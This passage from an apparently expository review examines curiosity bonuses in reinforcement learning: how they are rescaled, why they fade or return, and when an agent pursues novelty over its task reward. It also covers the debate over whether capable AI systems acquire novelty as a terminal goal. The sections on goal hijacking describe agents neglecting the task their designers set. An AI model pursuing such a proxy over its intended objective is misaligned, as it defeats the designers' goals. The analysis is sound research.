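Their run on Montezuma's Revenge partly supports each side of the dispute. LPM's bonus declined as the agent exhausted the part of the game it could reach. At around 20 million steps the agent entered a new region and the bonus shot up again, so a bonus can return after millions of steps near zero.

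### Rescaling

Designers rarely give the agent the raw bonus. Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which are discounted sums of bonuses. Their reason is that the size of a prediction error varies greatly between environments and over the course of training, which makes it hard to find one setting that works everywhere. Wan and colleagues go further and standardise the bonus:

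rescaled bonus = (bonus − μ) / σ

Here μ is a moving average of recent bonuses and σ is their standard deviation.

Suppose that early in training the raw bonuses average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that late in training both figures have fallen a hundredfold, to 0.01 and 0.005. An observation two standard deviations above the mean has a raw bonus of 2 early on and 0.02 later. After standardising, it earns

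(2 − 1) / 0.5 = +2 early, and (0.02 − 0.01) / 0.005 = +2 late

The rescaled bonus no longer decays. Its average stays at about zero throughout training, because anything more familiar than average carries a penalty, but it can still push the agent towards novelty as strongly as it did at the start.

How much of the decay remains depends on how much of the past the estimate of σ covers. The table shows this for a bonus that averages 1/√n once every state has been visited n times, with a spread that is always half the average. The bonus is divided by σ without subtracting the mean.

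| Visits per state | Raw average bonus | Divided by σ over all of training | Divided by σ over recent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 2 |

When σ is estimated over all of training, the estimate still includes the large early bonuses, so σ falls more slowly than the bonus does. But the early bonuses' share of the record shrinks as training continues, so the rescaled bonus falls only about sevenfold while the raw bonus falls a thousandfold. When σ is estimated with a short moving average, the rescaled bonus does not fall at all. Dividing by the spread of returns, as RND does, gives a similar pattern because returns are sums of bonuses and shrink with them.

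Bonuses are commonly scaled using short averages. Wan and colleagues keep 90% of the old estimate at each update, and in most of their MiniGrid tasks they update every 8,192 steps. After 150 updates, or about 1.2 million steps, the first estimate has a weight of about one in seven million. They also tried averaging over all of training but preferred the short average. For Never Give Up, they used only the latest batch's statistics. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this kind of scaling enlarges small differences between increasingly similar episodes.

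*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) uses the effect on purpose. Its agent predicts its own learned summary of future observations and gets a bonus for its errors. The method divides the bonus by a moving standard deviation, subtracts a moving average, and sets anything negative to zero. The agent therefore works first on whatever its model predicts worst. As those errors shrink, the ones it had ignored become the largest and start to earn a bonus. The formula in the paper's appendix adds 10⁻⁸ to the variance, so the standard deviation can't go below 0.0001, and the rescaled bonus begins to fade once the spread of the raw bonus is that small.

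Designers have good reasons to rescale bonuses. In the tests reported in *RLeXplore*, almost every kind of bonus needed rescaling, and agents with unscaled bonuses failed to explore. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) uses the settings recommended there, rescaling three of its four bonuses with a moving average and the fourth so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) reports multiplying the raw bonus by fixed numbers from 0.001 to 1 instead, but none worked well because the size of the bonus kept changing during training. That supports the skeptic's claim that raw bonuses shrink and explains why so few agents train on them.

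The same paper's solution fixes the ratio between the two rewards. It multiplies the task reward by

3 × average rescaled bonus / (1 − γ)

The fraction is the value of an endless stream of average bonuses, so reaching the goal is always worth about three times as much. A skeptic could accept that this keeps the bonus secondary to the goal, even though the bonus never fades.

Annealing still works after rescaling, since β multiplies the rescaled bonus. But then all of the fading has to come from β, and a designer who keeps β constant, expecting the bonus to shrink by itself, may be wrong about the bonus the agent receives. Published curves of falling bonuses can also mislead, because the raw bonus can approach zero while the rescaled bonus the agent trains on does not.

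### Forgetting

When a neural network forgets places the agent has already explored, its prediction error there rises again, and the bonus returns with it.

In *NovelD*, a later version of their *BeBold* paper, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with an RND agent in a maze. The agent explores the upper right corner, moves to the lower right, forgets the upper right, and goes back to explore it again. They label the picture hypothetical, but their measurements do show that RND explores unevenly. In a fixed maze of seven rooms, the RND agent was still stuck in the fifth room after 9.8 million steps, while an agent with their bonus had visited every room by 4.6 million.

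Forgetting may not be the cause, however. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents in four corridors that share an entrance. RND agents made about 70,000 visits to one corridor and 200 to another, averaged over four runs. But agents with an exact count-based bonus also explored unevenly, making 66,000 visits to one corridor and 8,000 to another, even though exact counts keep a complete record of past visits. An agent can get stuck in one area because it has learned to collect small, reliable bonuses there.

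*Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) provides better evidence by tracking the prediction error for one familiar observation, the agent's starting point. The researchers measured this error every 200 steps in environments that never reset, where the agent may not see its starting point again for a long time, and found that it rose. It also rose when they gradually lengthened the episodes. Frequent resets seem to prevent this by returning the agent to the same place, but an agent that runs continuously in a large world doesn't get those resets.

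Keeping old data helps prevent forgetting. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) describes forgetting in RND, whose predictor learns mainly from recently visited states. It proposes storing earlier states with their target outputs and continuing to train on them. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), researchers put an object into an agent's environment after 500,000 steps and removed it after 1.5 million. The agent kept a large store of past experience, and its model's error on the object did not rise after the removal. When the researchers emptied the store as they removed the object, the error became much worse. Forgetting is therefore avoidable, at least over a million steps, but avoiding it depends on the stored data, which is separate from the bonus formula.

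Learning-progress bonuses can also rise again when an agent forgets. *CURIOUS* (2018) describes an agent that practises several skills and favours those where its ability is changing fastest. In one run, when it lost a skill it had mastered, the measure of progress for that skill rose and the agent went back to practise it. The returning bonus was useful here because the agent had something to relearn.

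### Uneven decay

The guarantees for count-based bonuses require the bonus to become small everywhere. With RND, the bonus may stay high in some states long after it has faded in others with the same number of visits.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, measured how far bonuses were from their ideal values on a fixed dataset, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Before training, every state should have the same bonus, because the agent has seen none of them. After training, the bonuses should follow 1/√n, where n is the number of times a state appears in the data. RND's divergence from the ideal was 0.038 before training and 0.095 after it. Their own method, DRND, scored 0.007 and 0.048, which cut the mismatch after training by about half.

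DRND builds counting into the prediction task:

1. Create several random target networks and freeze them.
2. Each time the agent visits a state, pick one target at random and train the predictor on its output.
3. After n visits, the best possible prediction is the average of the n outputs drawn so far.
4. Compare that prediction with the true average over all the targets. The expected squared gap is the targets' variance divided by n.

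Dividing by the variance leaves an estimate of 1/n, and its square root can serve as a count-based bonus. After four visits, the bonus should be about 0.5. The estimate is unreliable when n is small, so Yang and colleagues add an ordinary prediction error, which matters most early on.

This works only if the predictor actually learns the average. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, make that condition explicit for a similar method. They limit the bonus by the sum of two terms:

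σ²/n + (gap between the current predictor and the best possible one)

Here σ² is the variance of the random targets. A rigorous upper bound needs a factor of 2 in front of the sum, but this doesn't affect the argument. The first term has to fall with every visit. The second term is the fourth source of error on Burda and colleagues' list, and no number of visits is guaranteed to eliminate it.

### The alarm environment

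A bonus can fade without sending the agent to the right place, even when its counts or beliefs are perfect. Viteri and colleagues work this out exactly for the machine with an alarm, where the agent chooses at startup between inspecting the machine and playing with its display.

An agent that inspects learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring and sees a random colour, but the display stays blank. An agent that plays gets a random digit and colour at startup. After that, it chooses which of two digits the display shows, while a fair coin flip determines which of two colours appears. Display steps alternate with alarm steps, and in both modes the agent notices if the alarm rings. Viteri and colleagues assign probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm step, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

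| | Inspecting | Playing |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus over 10,000 steps | At most 202 | At least 278 if the agent always picks the second digit |
| Expected surprise over unlimited time | 3 bits | Infinite, at about half a bit per step |
| Expected information gain over unlimited time | 2 bits, 1 of them at startup | 2 bits, none at startup |

The count-based bonus depends on how often each of four possible observations has occurred. After H steps, its total lies between √H and 4√H for every policy. The upper limit comes from spreading the steps evenly over the four observations, which gives at most 4 × 2√(H/4). The total therefore grows without limit, while the average per step goes to zero. After 10,000 steps, the total is between 100 and 400 and the average is between 0.01 and 0.04.

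An agent that inspects sees almost only blanks, so its total bonus over H steps is at most 2√H + 2. An agent that plays spreads its observations over more labels and can earn at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. Playing therefore earns more from 64 steps onward, and the gap keeps widening, even though the infinite totals and the long-run averages tie.

With the surprise bonus, each choice gives 2 bits at startup. Inspecting then leaves only one more bit of expected surprise, about when the alarm will ring. Playing leaves 2 bits of expected surprise about the alarm, plus 1 bit for the colour at every display step. Playing never gives less expected surprise than inspecting at any step, so discounting can't reverse the preference for playing. After 1,000 steps, the player has collected about 504 bits, compared with 3 for the inspector.

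Information gain does better, because it can't exceed the uncertainty in the agent's initial beliefs:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2 bits

An agent that inspects gets one of those bits immediately, so any discounting or finite horizon favours inspection. Over unlimited time without discounting, however, the player also collects 2 bits just by waiting, so an agent that maximises this total has no reason to inspect. After ten silent alarm steps, the player puts the chance that the alarm will still ring at 1 in 1,025. This is close to certainty on average, but no finite silence rules out a later alarm.

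A finite total doesn't guarantee good exploration either. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, four unknown bits describe the world. One option reveals all four at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. If the bonus is the total change in the agent's probabilities at each step, the first option earns 1.875, while the second earns 1 for each bit, or 3 in total. Both totals are finite and both bonuses stop, but an agent maximizing its total bonus would choose the second option and never learn the fourth bit.

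### Which bonuses fade

The first nine rows describe raw bonuses. The last two show what rescaling does to any of them.

| Bonus | Does it fade? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong count or pseudo-count | Yes | The number of states the agent can tell apart grows more slowly than the number of steps |
| Lifelong elliptical bonus | Yes | The number of features grows more slowly than the number of steps, and old features keep their meaning |
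| Difference in novelty between neighbouring states (BeBold, NovelD) | Yes | The underlying measure of novelty fades |
| Information gain | Yes | The agent's initial beliefs allow for the true environment or ones very close to it; the total is finite only if their entropy is |
| Learning progress | Yes, even for noise | It returns when the agent forgets or reaches something new |
| RND | Usually | The predictor retains what it learned and generalises across random images |
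| Error in predicting the next observation | Partly | It reaches zero only if the world is predictable and the model is strong enough |
| Surprise (−log q) | Not in a random world | It reaches zero only if the agent can learn to predict every observation with certainty |
| Episodic bonus (Never Give Up, E3B, RIDE) | Not over training | It fades within an episode at most, then resets |
| Any bonus divided by its spread over all of training | Much more slowly | The large early bonuses still count in the estimate |
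| Any bonus rescaled by a short moving average | No | The designer has to anneal β, or the raw spread has to fall below the formula's floor |

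## Whether the task reward wins when it conflicts with the bonus

A bonus that never fades may do no lasting harm if the task reward outweighs it. Whether it does depends on the sizes of the two rewards, how far ahead the agent looks, and what happens once the agent reaches its goal.

### When wandering beats finishing

The post *Goal Hijacking* describes the simplest conflict. Reaching a goal gives the agent a reward R and ends the episode. The agent can instead wander through a world so vast that it collects a novelty bonus on every step, even with the bonus working exactly as its designer intended.

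Suppose the bonus is a steady r per step before multiplication by β, and the goal is T steps away. An agent that wanders for ever collects

βr + γβr + γ²βr + … = βr/(1 − γ)

An agent that goes to the goal collects the same bonus for T steps and then R:

βr(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀR

Subtracting the second value from the first leaves

γᵀ × [βr/(1 − γ) − R]

The factor γᵀ is always positive, so it changes the size of the difference but not its sign. Wandering is therefore better exactly when

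βr/(1 − γ) > R

however far away the goal is. Both agents collect the same bonuses for the first T steps, so only what follows can separate them. Distance does matter if the route to the goal is familiar and earns no bonus. Wandering then wins whenever βr/(1 − γ) exceeds γᵀR, which is easier when the goal is far away.

With a bonus weight of β = 0.01, a discount factor of γ = 0.999 and a task reward of R = 1, wandering forever for a bonus of r per step is worth 10r, which is more than reaching the goal is worth until r falls below 0.1. A 1/√n bonus falls to that level after 100 visits to each state. If the bonus stays at 0.5 because the agent keeps finding new states, wandering remains worth 5, compared with 1 for the goal.

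The same threshold applies when the bonus falls over time. An agent standing next to the goal gains βr by waiting one more step and loses (1 − γ)R, which is 0.001 in the example. Its best policy is to wait until r falls to 0.1 and then finish.

The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor. The table keeps β = 0.01 and R = 1.

| Discount factor γ | Bonus r at which the two are equal | Visits before a 1/√n bonus falls that far | Value of wandering at a steady r of 0.5 |
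|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 50 |

An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would finish the task even in a world with a steady bonus of 0.5, but would neglect the task if γ were 0.999.

*Goal Hijacking* points out that a designer could in principle set the task reward R above the value of any stream of bonuses, because discounting limits that value. The post still considers neglect of the task a practical danger, because plentiful novelty can outweigh a single, distant reward. One remedy it suggests is a bonus whose total over all visits is finite. The condition doesn't require a finite total, though. A 1/√n bonus has an infinite total but still falls below the threshold in a limited world.

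The conflict changes if the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. If the agent receives R once and can then keep exploring, it still earns bonuses afterward, so collecting any positive R increases its return unless the detour loses more than R in bonuses. If the agent receives R on every step it stays at the goal but earns no bonus there, the return from staying is R/(1 − γ). Wandering then gives a higher return only if βr is greater than R, which in the example requires a bonus above 100 per step.

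A designer can also let the agent count bonuses from later episodes. By finishing, the agent then loses only the bonuses it misses while it crosses familiar ground again. Burda and colleagues chose this for RND, though they were worried about the agent being too cautious rather than neglecting the task. They imagine a player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If bonuses after a game over didn't count, she would be too afraid of losing to try. They still had the agent count task rewards only within the current game, because otherwise it could collect a reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this endlessly.

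### RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge

In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained some agents on the RND bonus alone, without the game's score. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. In the best setting, which counted bonuses across games and used γ = 0.999, one of five runs found 21 rooms, and four of the five reached a best score of 6,700. That is above the human average, but a best score is easier to achieve than an average. The agents scored because they needed objects such as keys to reach new rooms. In this game, the bonus and the task mostly reward the same actions, at least while handling those objects is still novel.

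Once agents trained on both rewards ran out of familiar ways to score, they began playing with the skull and the laser gates and getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues describe this under the heading "Dancing with skulls". They saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!, but report no counts of how often it happened.

The dance shows what the agent does when it estimates that little task reward remains, so it is weak evidence that curiosity beats the task. Burda and colleagues used the agent's own estimate of future task reward to judge which rewards it could reliably get. By that estimate, the agent had little task reward left to lose by dying. It would also lose little of the bonus, because the bonus stream continued into the next game.

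Hopping over a skull still counts against the bonus as a search aid, because the agent is collecting novelty without looking for the game's remaining rewards. There were more to find, since one longer run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

The same experiments include a case where the task reward outweighed the bonus and the agent did worse as a result. The last room of the first level lies behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward, so the agent rarely saved them. A stronger bonus might have improved the final score.

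Another bonus rewarded errors in predicting the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with this bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions made each crossing unpredictable. It scored 400 on average, less than a sixth of the score without a bonus. This is much closer to the neglect condition, since the agent never stopped earning a bonus at the doorway.

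### Comparisons across many Atari games

Montezuma's Revenge is unusual because it has few rewards and much to explore. In games with frequent rewards, a bonus is less useful and can interfere more with the task reward. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reported a lower score in Q\*bert with a bonus than without one. The prediction model adapted too slowly when the game changed dramatically, so almost every state earned a nearly equal bonus. Such a bonus can't guide exploration, but it could reward survival regardless of score in a game that ends when the player runs out of lives.

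*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) concluded that bonuses typically hurt performance on easier games. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues followed it with a fuller comparison, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), which added each bonus to the same learning agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They tested ICM, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count. For comparison, they trained an agent with no bonus that took random actions more often at first, then 1% of the time. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, trained for 200 million frames, and averaged five runs.

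The pseudo-count and RND agents all scored close to 5,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, far above the agent that used random actions. In six other games known for difficult exploration, random actions did about as well as the bonuses, and significantly better in Gravitar. Across 60 games, the bonuses raised the score in a few and lowered it by roughly as much in others. The gains were not concentrated in the games that needed exploration.

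Some differences were very large. After 50 million frames of Seaquest, the agent with a pseudo-count bonus based on a simple density model scored 19,228, while the agent that explored with random actions scored 4,916. In Robotank, the pseudo-count agent scored 4.6 and the random-action agent scored 62.2. The RND agent scored close to the random-action agent in both games.

Tuning on a single game might explain the poor results elsewhere, so Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five other games. Scores improved on those five, but the overall conclusion did not change. Training for a billion frames did not help much either. In games where exploration is hard, scores mostly levelled off and sometimes fell, and only RND gained from the extra training in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers suggest that the bonus may collapse when an agent can make no further progress. In that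 case the bonus fades, as skeptics expect, but the task is still unsolved.

The bonus was too small for the neglect condition to explain the losses. The best coefficient for the simple pseudo-count was 0.0005 and γ was 0.99, so even an endless stream of bonuses for states with a pseudo-count of 1 would be worth only 0.05. Atari agents usually train with each scoring event counted as at most 1, so a single point would be worth 20 times as much as that stream. The bonus must have caused the losses in some other way, probably by changing what the agent tried and learned early on. An agent can't compare a good strategy's value with the bonus if it never discovers that strategy.

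### Letting the task reward set the weight

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduces EIPO, a method that adjusts the bonus during training. EIPO trains one policy on the task reward alone and a second, mixed policy on the task reward plus the bonus. The mixed policy must earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy could.

Nobody knows in advance what the best task-only policy would earn, so EIPO compares the mixed policy with the current task-only one. The mixed policy maximises

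(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and EIPO regularly updates α by the rule

new α = old α − step size × (task reward of mixed policy − task reward of task-only policy)

The task rewards in the brackets are discounted totals, which EIPO estimates from recent play. If exploration makes the mixed policy earn less than the task-only policy, the bracket is negative and α rises, so the bonus counts for less. If exploration makes it earn more, α falls and the bonus counts for more. The bonus has two-thirds the weight of the task reward at the starting value of α = 0.5, and one-fifth at α = 4.

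Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small map. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a spot near the top. Dots appear in new random places along a corridor at the bottom each episode, which keeps the corridor novel. Averaged over five runs, agents with a fixed RND bonus did worse than agents with no bonus, because the dots distracted them. The EIPO agents did best. Their α fell for about the first half-million steps, levelled off as they found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps.

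In this map the task reward continues for as long as the agent stays, so it could easily outweigh the bonus once the agent knows about it. But a distracted agent may never find the reward, so it can start neglecting the task long before it faces the choice that the condition describes.

They then trained agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method on each game and the same bonus coefficient for all games. Most runs lasted 49 million frames. Averaged over the games, a run with a fixed RND bonus had a 49% chance of beating a run without one, with a confidence interval of 46% to 52%. For EIPO the chance was 65%.

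Of the 60 games in Chen and colleagues' list of mean scores, the fixed bonus lowered the score in 29, raised it in 29 and left it unchanged in two. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, but some are not:

| Game | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Fixed bonus, task reward rescaled | Decaying bonus | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
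| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

The decaying bonus and EIPO also use the rescaled task reward, so the fairer comparison for both is the column for rescaling alone. In James Bond, rescaling alone removed the whole loss without any reduction in the bonus. Across the 60 games, the number that scored lower with the bonus than without it fell from 29 to 21 with rescaling alone, and to 12 with EIPO. Mismatched units between the two rewards therefore explain part of why curiosity seems to beat the task, but Elevator Action shows that they don't explain all of it.

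EIPO's protection also reduces the bonus's benefit in games where exploration helps. In the 30 games where Chen and colleagues list RND as doing better than no bonus, the median score was 1.22 times the no-bonus score with RND and 1.13 times with EIPO. They adjusted all these scores for the score of random play.

Tuning β for each game did not work as well as EIPO. Chen and colleagues tried five values of β in each of six games, with bonuses ranging from much smaller than the task reward to much larger, and no fixed ratio between the two rewards worked consistently. James Bond is considered easy to explore, but a bonus larger than the task reward worked better there than a small one.

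Annealing the bonus did better overall than keeping it fixed, but EIPO beat the annealed bonus with a probability of 59%. α rose during training in most games, which fits the skeptic's expectation that exploration matters less as the agent learns, but it fell in some. In Carnival, scores jumped near the end of training as EIPO gave the bonus more weight.

*Goal Hijacking* suggests keeping the agent's policy close to one trained without a bonus as another protection. Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea by penalising the mixed policy for differing from the task-only one. This agent scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. Staying close to a task-only policy that has never found a reward prevents the exploration needed to find one.

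EIPO also has trouble when the bonus directly opposes the task. In Kaboom, the screen flashes a rapid series of bright colours when the agent dies, so an ICM agent earns a large bonus for dying. It therefore did worse than the no-bonus agent, and EIPO narrowed that gap. In the racing game Enduro, EIPO with ICM did poorly because raising α shrinks the bonus's relative weight but never makes it zero.

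### When the task reward discourages exploration

The task reward can also punish the exploration that the task requires. Malegaonkar and colleagues studied this in August 2026 with a game called MysteryPath. The agent sees its position and a goal, but not the path between them. A step off the path sends it back to the start. The path stays the same until the episode ends, after at most 128 steps, so the agent has to learn it by making mistakes and remembering them.

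In the basic version, the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal. In the penalty version, it also loses 1/128, or about 0.008, for each step off the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six kinds of neural network for 20 million steps, with ten runs of each, and compared training without a bonus to training with E3B or NovelD, two bonuses that depend on novelty within an episode.

Without a bonus, all six networks ended the penalty version with a success rate of zero. The agents stopped falling off the path, stayed on squares they had learned were safe, and let the time run out. They still moved randomly within that area rather than following a fixed routine, but they no longer took any steps they could learn from.

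In the runs with listed timings, agents with either bonus first reached the goal within 10,000 steps. The best network for this version, GatedDeltaNet, eventually succeeded in 58% of episodes with E3B and 59% with NovelD. It fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.055 against a reward of 1, so the frozen agents were giving up more reward than they saved in penalties.

Averaged over training, E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty, but NovelD's was only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus doesn't rescue learning by being larger than the penalty. The averages leave some doubt, because NovelD rewards only the first visit to an observation in each episode. If it gave a bonus on one step in ten, the bonus on those steps would be about three times the penalty. The agent could then gain from a risky step even though the average bonus is small.

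Another version of the game tests the reasoning behind the neglect condition by using a small steady reward in place of the bonus. The agent receives 0.1/128, or about 0.0008, each time it re-enters a square it already knows. With γ = 0.995, collecting this reward forever is worth at most 0.16, well below the reward of 1 for the goal, so the best policy is still to go to the goal. Yet the success rates of the five networks with memory fell to 2–7%, from 14–20% in the basic version. Adding E3B raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate to 62%, almost exactly what it achieved with E3B in the basic version.

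These agents neglected the goal even though they had no reason to under the condition. A reward can be too small to change the best policy and still large enough to keep an agent stuck on a worse one while it learns. This weakens any argument that a bonus is safe just because it is small, but in this case the agents got stuck because of a reward for familiar areas, and a novelty bonus fixed the problem.

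In one case from the same study, the agent received 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, so the task reward already encouraged the right behaviour. Adding E3B lowered the average success rate of the five networks with memory from 49% to 39%, while adding NovelD raised it slightly to 51%. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the drop to E3B's larger bonus on every step, which they say interfered with the task reward.

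### What small worlds show about capable agents

Skeptics can take these results as evidence about weak learners. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that researchers classed several Atari games as hard to explore because DQN, which explored by taking random actions, failed at them, and that stronger agents no longer do. Rainbow replays important past experiences more often, so it may not need a bonus to return to rare events. On this view, better agents will need smaller bonuses or none, and the conflict will disappear because designers will stop rewarding novelty.

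Results on MysteryPath also give the skeptic some support. In the basic version, E3B raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 17% to 63% and that of GRU, an older type of network, from 14% to 18%. A network with no memory dropped from 6% to almost zero. Only the networks that could remember the path turned the extra exploration into task reward. But MysteryPath requires exploration, so these results are weak evidence about a capable agent whose task is easy and whose surroundings are interesting.

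The critic's reading starts from the same difference between small agents and capable ones. *Goal Hijacking* treats neglect of the task as a rational choice by an agent that adds up its rewards correctly. If β, r and γ favour wandering, a better optimiser is more likely to discover this and act on it. A weak agent might finish the task only because it never found out how much novelty was available. A capable agent may also reach places that a weaker one can't, which would keep r high for longer.

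The critic's case is stronger for agents that look further ahead. Most of the Atari agents here used γ = 0.99, which gives little weight to anything more than a few hundred steps away. With the pseudo-count coefficient of 0.0005, an endless stream of bonuses of 1 per step is worth 0.05 points at γ = 0.99 and 5 points at γ = 0.9999. A designer who tuned β on agents with a short horizon and reused it for one with a longer horizon could therefore make a previously negligible bonus more attractive than the task reward.

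## Whether a trained agent comes to want novelty for its own sake

A designer can end any conflict between the two rewards by setting β to zero, but the agent keeps the weights that the bonus helped to train. If those weights make it pursue new experience for its own sake, as a terminal goal, removing the bonus comes too late to prevent that. Skeptics expect that without the bonus, the agent will explore only where exploring helps with the task. The writers who have argued about this mostly have in mind future AI systems much more capable than a game-playing agent.

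### Exploring without liking it

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* imagines an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it devotes a lot of resources to finding better ways to make them and to gather raw materials. It searches less as it finds fewer improvements, and eventually it repeats the best method it has found without getting bored.

Suppose testing a new method means losing one day's output and has a 10% chance of raising output by 5%. With D days left, the average gain is 0.1 × 0.05 × D = 0.005D days of output, so the test is worthwhile only if more than about 200 days remain. Once the best ideas are used up and the chance falls to 1%, more than 2,000 days must remain. An agent that explores only to raise its output will stop when the average gain no longer exceeds the lost day, even if no one anneals a bonus.

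*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this the value of information. In its example, a superintelligent AI that wants tasty cheesecake might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying different cheesecakes, then make only the best one forever. The supplement also considers discoveries that seem to require idle curiosity, such as treasure under an odd patch of soil. An agent could notice that investigating oddities has often been useful and adopt a policy of doing so when it takes few resources.

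Humans, by contrast, evolved to like novelty itself, much as people enjoy sex even when they use birth control. Skeptics can cite the essay's paperclip maker as an ideal agent that explores without valuing novelty. Critics can reply that designers train agents by rewarding behaviour, which is closer to what evolution did. According to the supplement, large language models may also end up with useful strategies mixed into their terminal goals, and an AI with a curiosity drive might choose to replace that drive with a more efficient calculation.

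Human curiosity is weaker evidence than it seems that a trained agent would keep seeking novelty after its bonus ends. In Steven Byrnes's account of the brain, a small part produces innate drives by sending reward signals to the rest, which learns throughout life. If curiosity is one of these drives, people who enjoy novelty are still receiving the bonus, like an agent whose β remains above zero. In that case, evolution shows that selection can produce a built-in curiosity reward, but not that curiosity outlasts the reward.

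Tim Tyler, replying to Yudkowsky's essay, argued that the paperclip maker stops exploring only because it has exhausted its search space. An efficient agent in a mostly unexplored space avoids searching the same region repeatedly, which looks like boredom from outside. Tyler considers boredom a universal instrumental value, and partly instrumental in humans too. Yudkowsky later agreed that efficient agents would converge on one way of balancing exploration against repetition, but said this balance would lead to a future people would find worthless. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky gave little argument for this.

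Their dispute is partly about how long an agent can keep making useful discoveries. In an open world these might never run out, as with Zhu and Van Roy's endless wall of switches, so an agent that never stops exploring does not necessarily value novelty for its own sake.

### Where curiosity pays

Soares, in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, separates three meanings of "curiosity": something people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help in understanding the world. An AI needs the behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and pursuing it until it has an explanation, but that doesn't mean it will value them as ends. Similarly, he argues, an AI can avoid trucks because a collision would stop it from fetching coffee, without fearing death. He doesn't rule out an AI developing something like a human drive.

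One commenter objected that a superintelligent AI could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but a curiosity drive may be how it becomes superintelligent.

In another comment, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents learn curiosity only where it increases reward. The environment must contain some novelty, but not so much that learning about it is useless. The agent must be able to use what it learns, remember it, and live long enough to make up for the reward it lost while exploring. Animals have to learn from their own experience, but robots can copy one another's weights and pool what they learn. Each robot could commit to one theory of the world and act on it until it succeeded or broke down. The shared model would learn from the results, so the fleet would explore well even if no robot was curious.

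Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested several of these conditions in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to choose between three slot machines or to cross a grid with hidden holes. The model received only task reward. The payouts or the map stayed the same for a number of episodes and then changed. In the table, random play scores 0 and an agent with perfect knowledge scores 1.

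| Average episodes before a change | Memory (tokens) | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.05 | not reported |

With stable payouts and enough memory, the model outscored Thompson sampling, which reached 0.61. The advantage disappeared when nothing carried over to the next episode or the model's memory was too short to retain it. Rentschler and Roberts also expected exploration to vanish if training gave no weight to later episodes. Without that weight, the score fell to 0.41 on the grid but hardly changed with the slot machines. They attribute this to the model's choices varying almost randomly when it has little evidence and settling down as evidence accumulates.

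The researchers generated all the training data with random actions, so the model learned from exploration that they supplied. They also judged exploration mainly by the score. Still, the results support Gwern's claim that exploratory behaviour can appear without a bonus and depends on whether it leads to more reward.

### Reward as a training signal

Byrnes takes a position between the two sides. He thinks an AI needs a curiosity drive early in training, because an agent that knows nothing can't work out that information is useful, but that the designer can probably switch the drive off later. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell would still look for surprises, because it would have learned that this helps. Byrnes compares this to a chess program, which can learn to protect its queen without a special reward.

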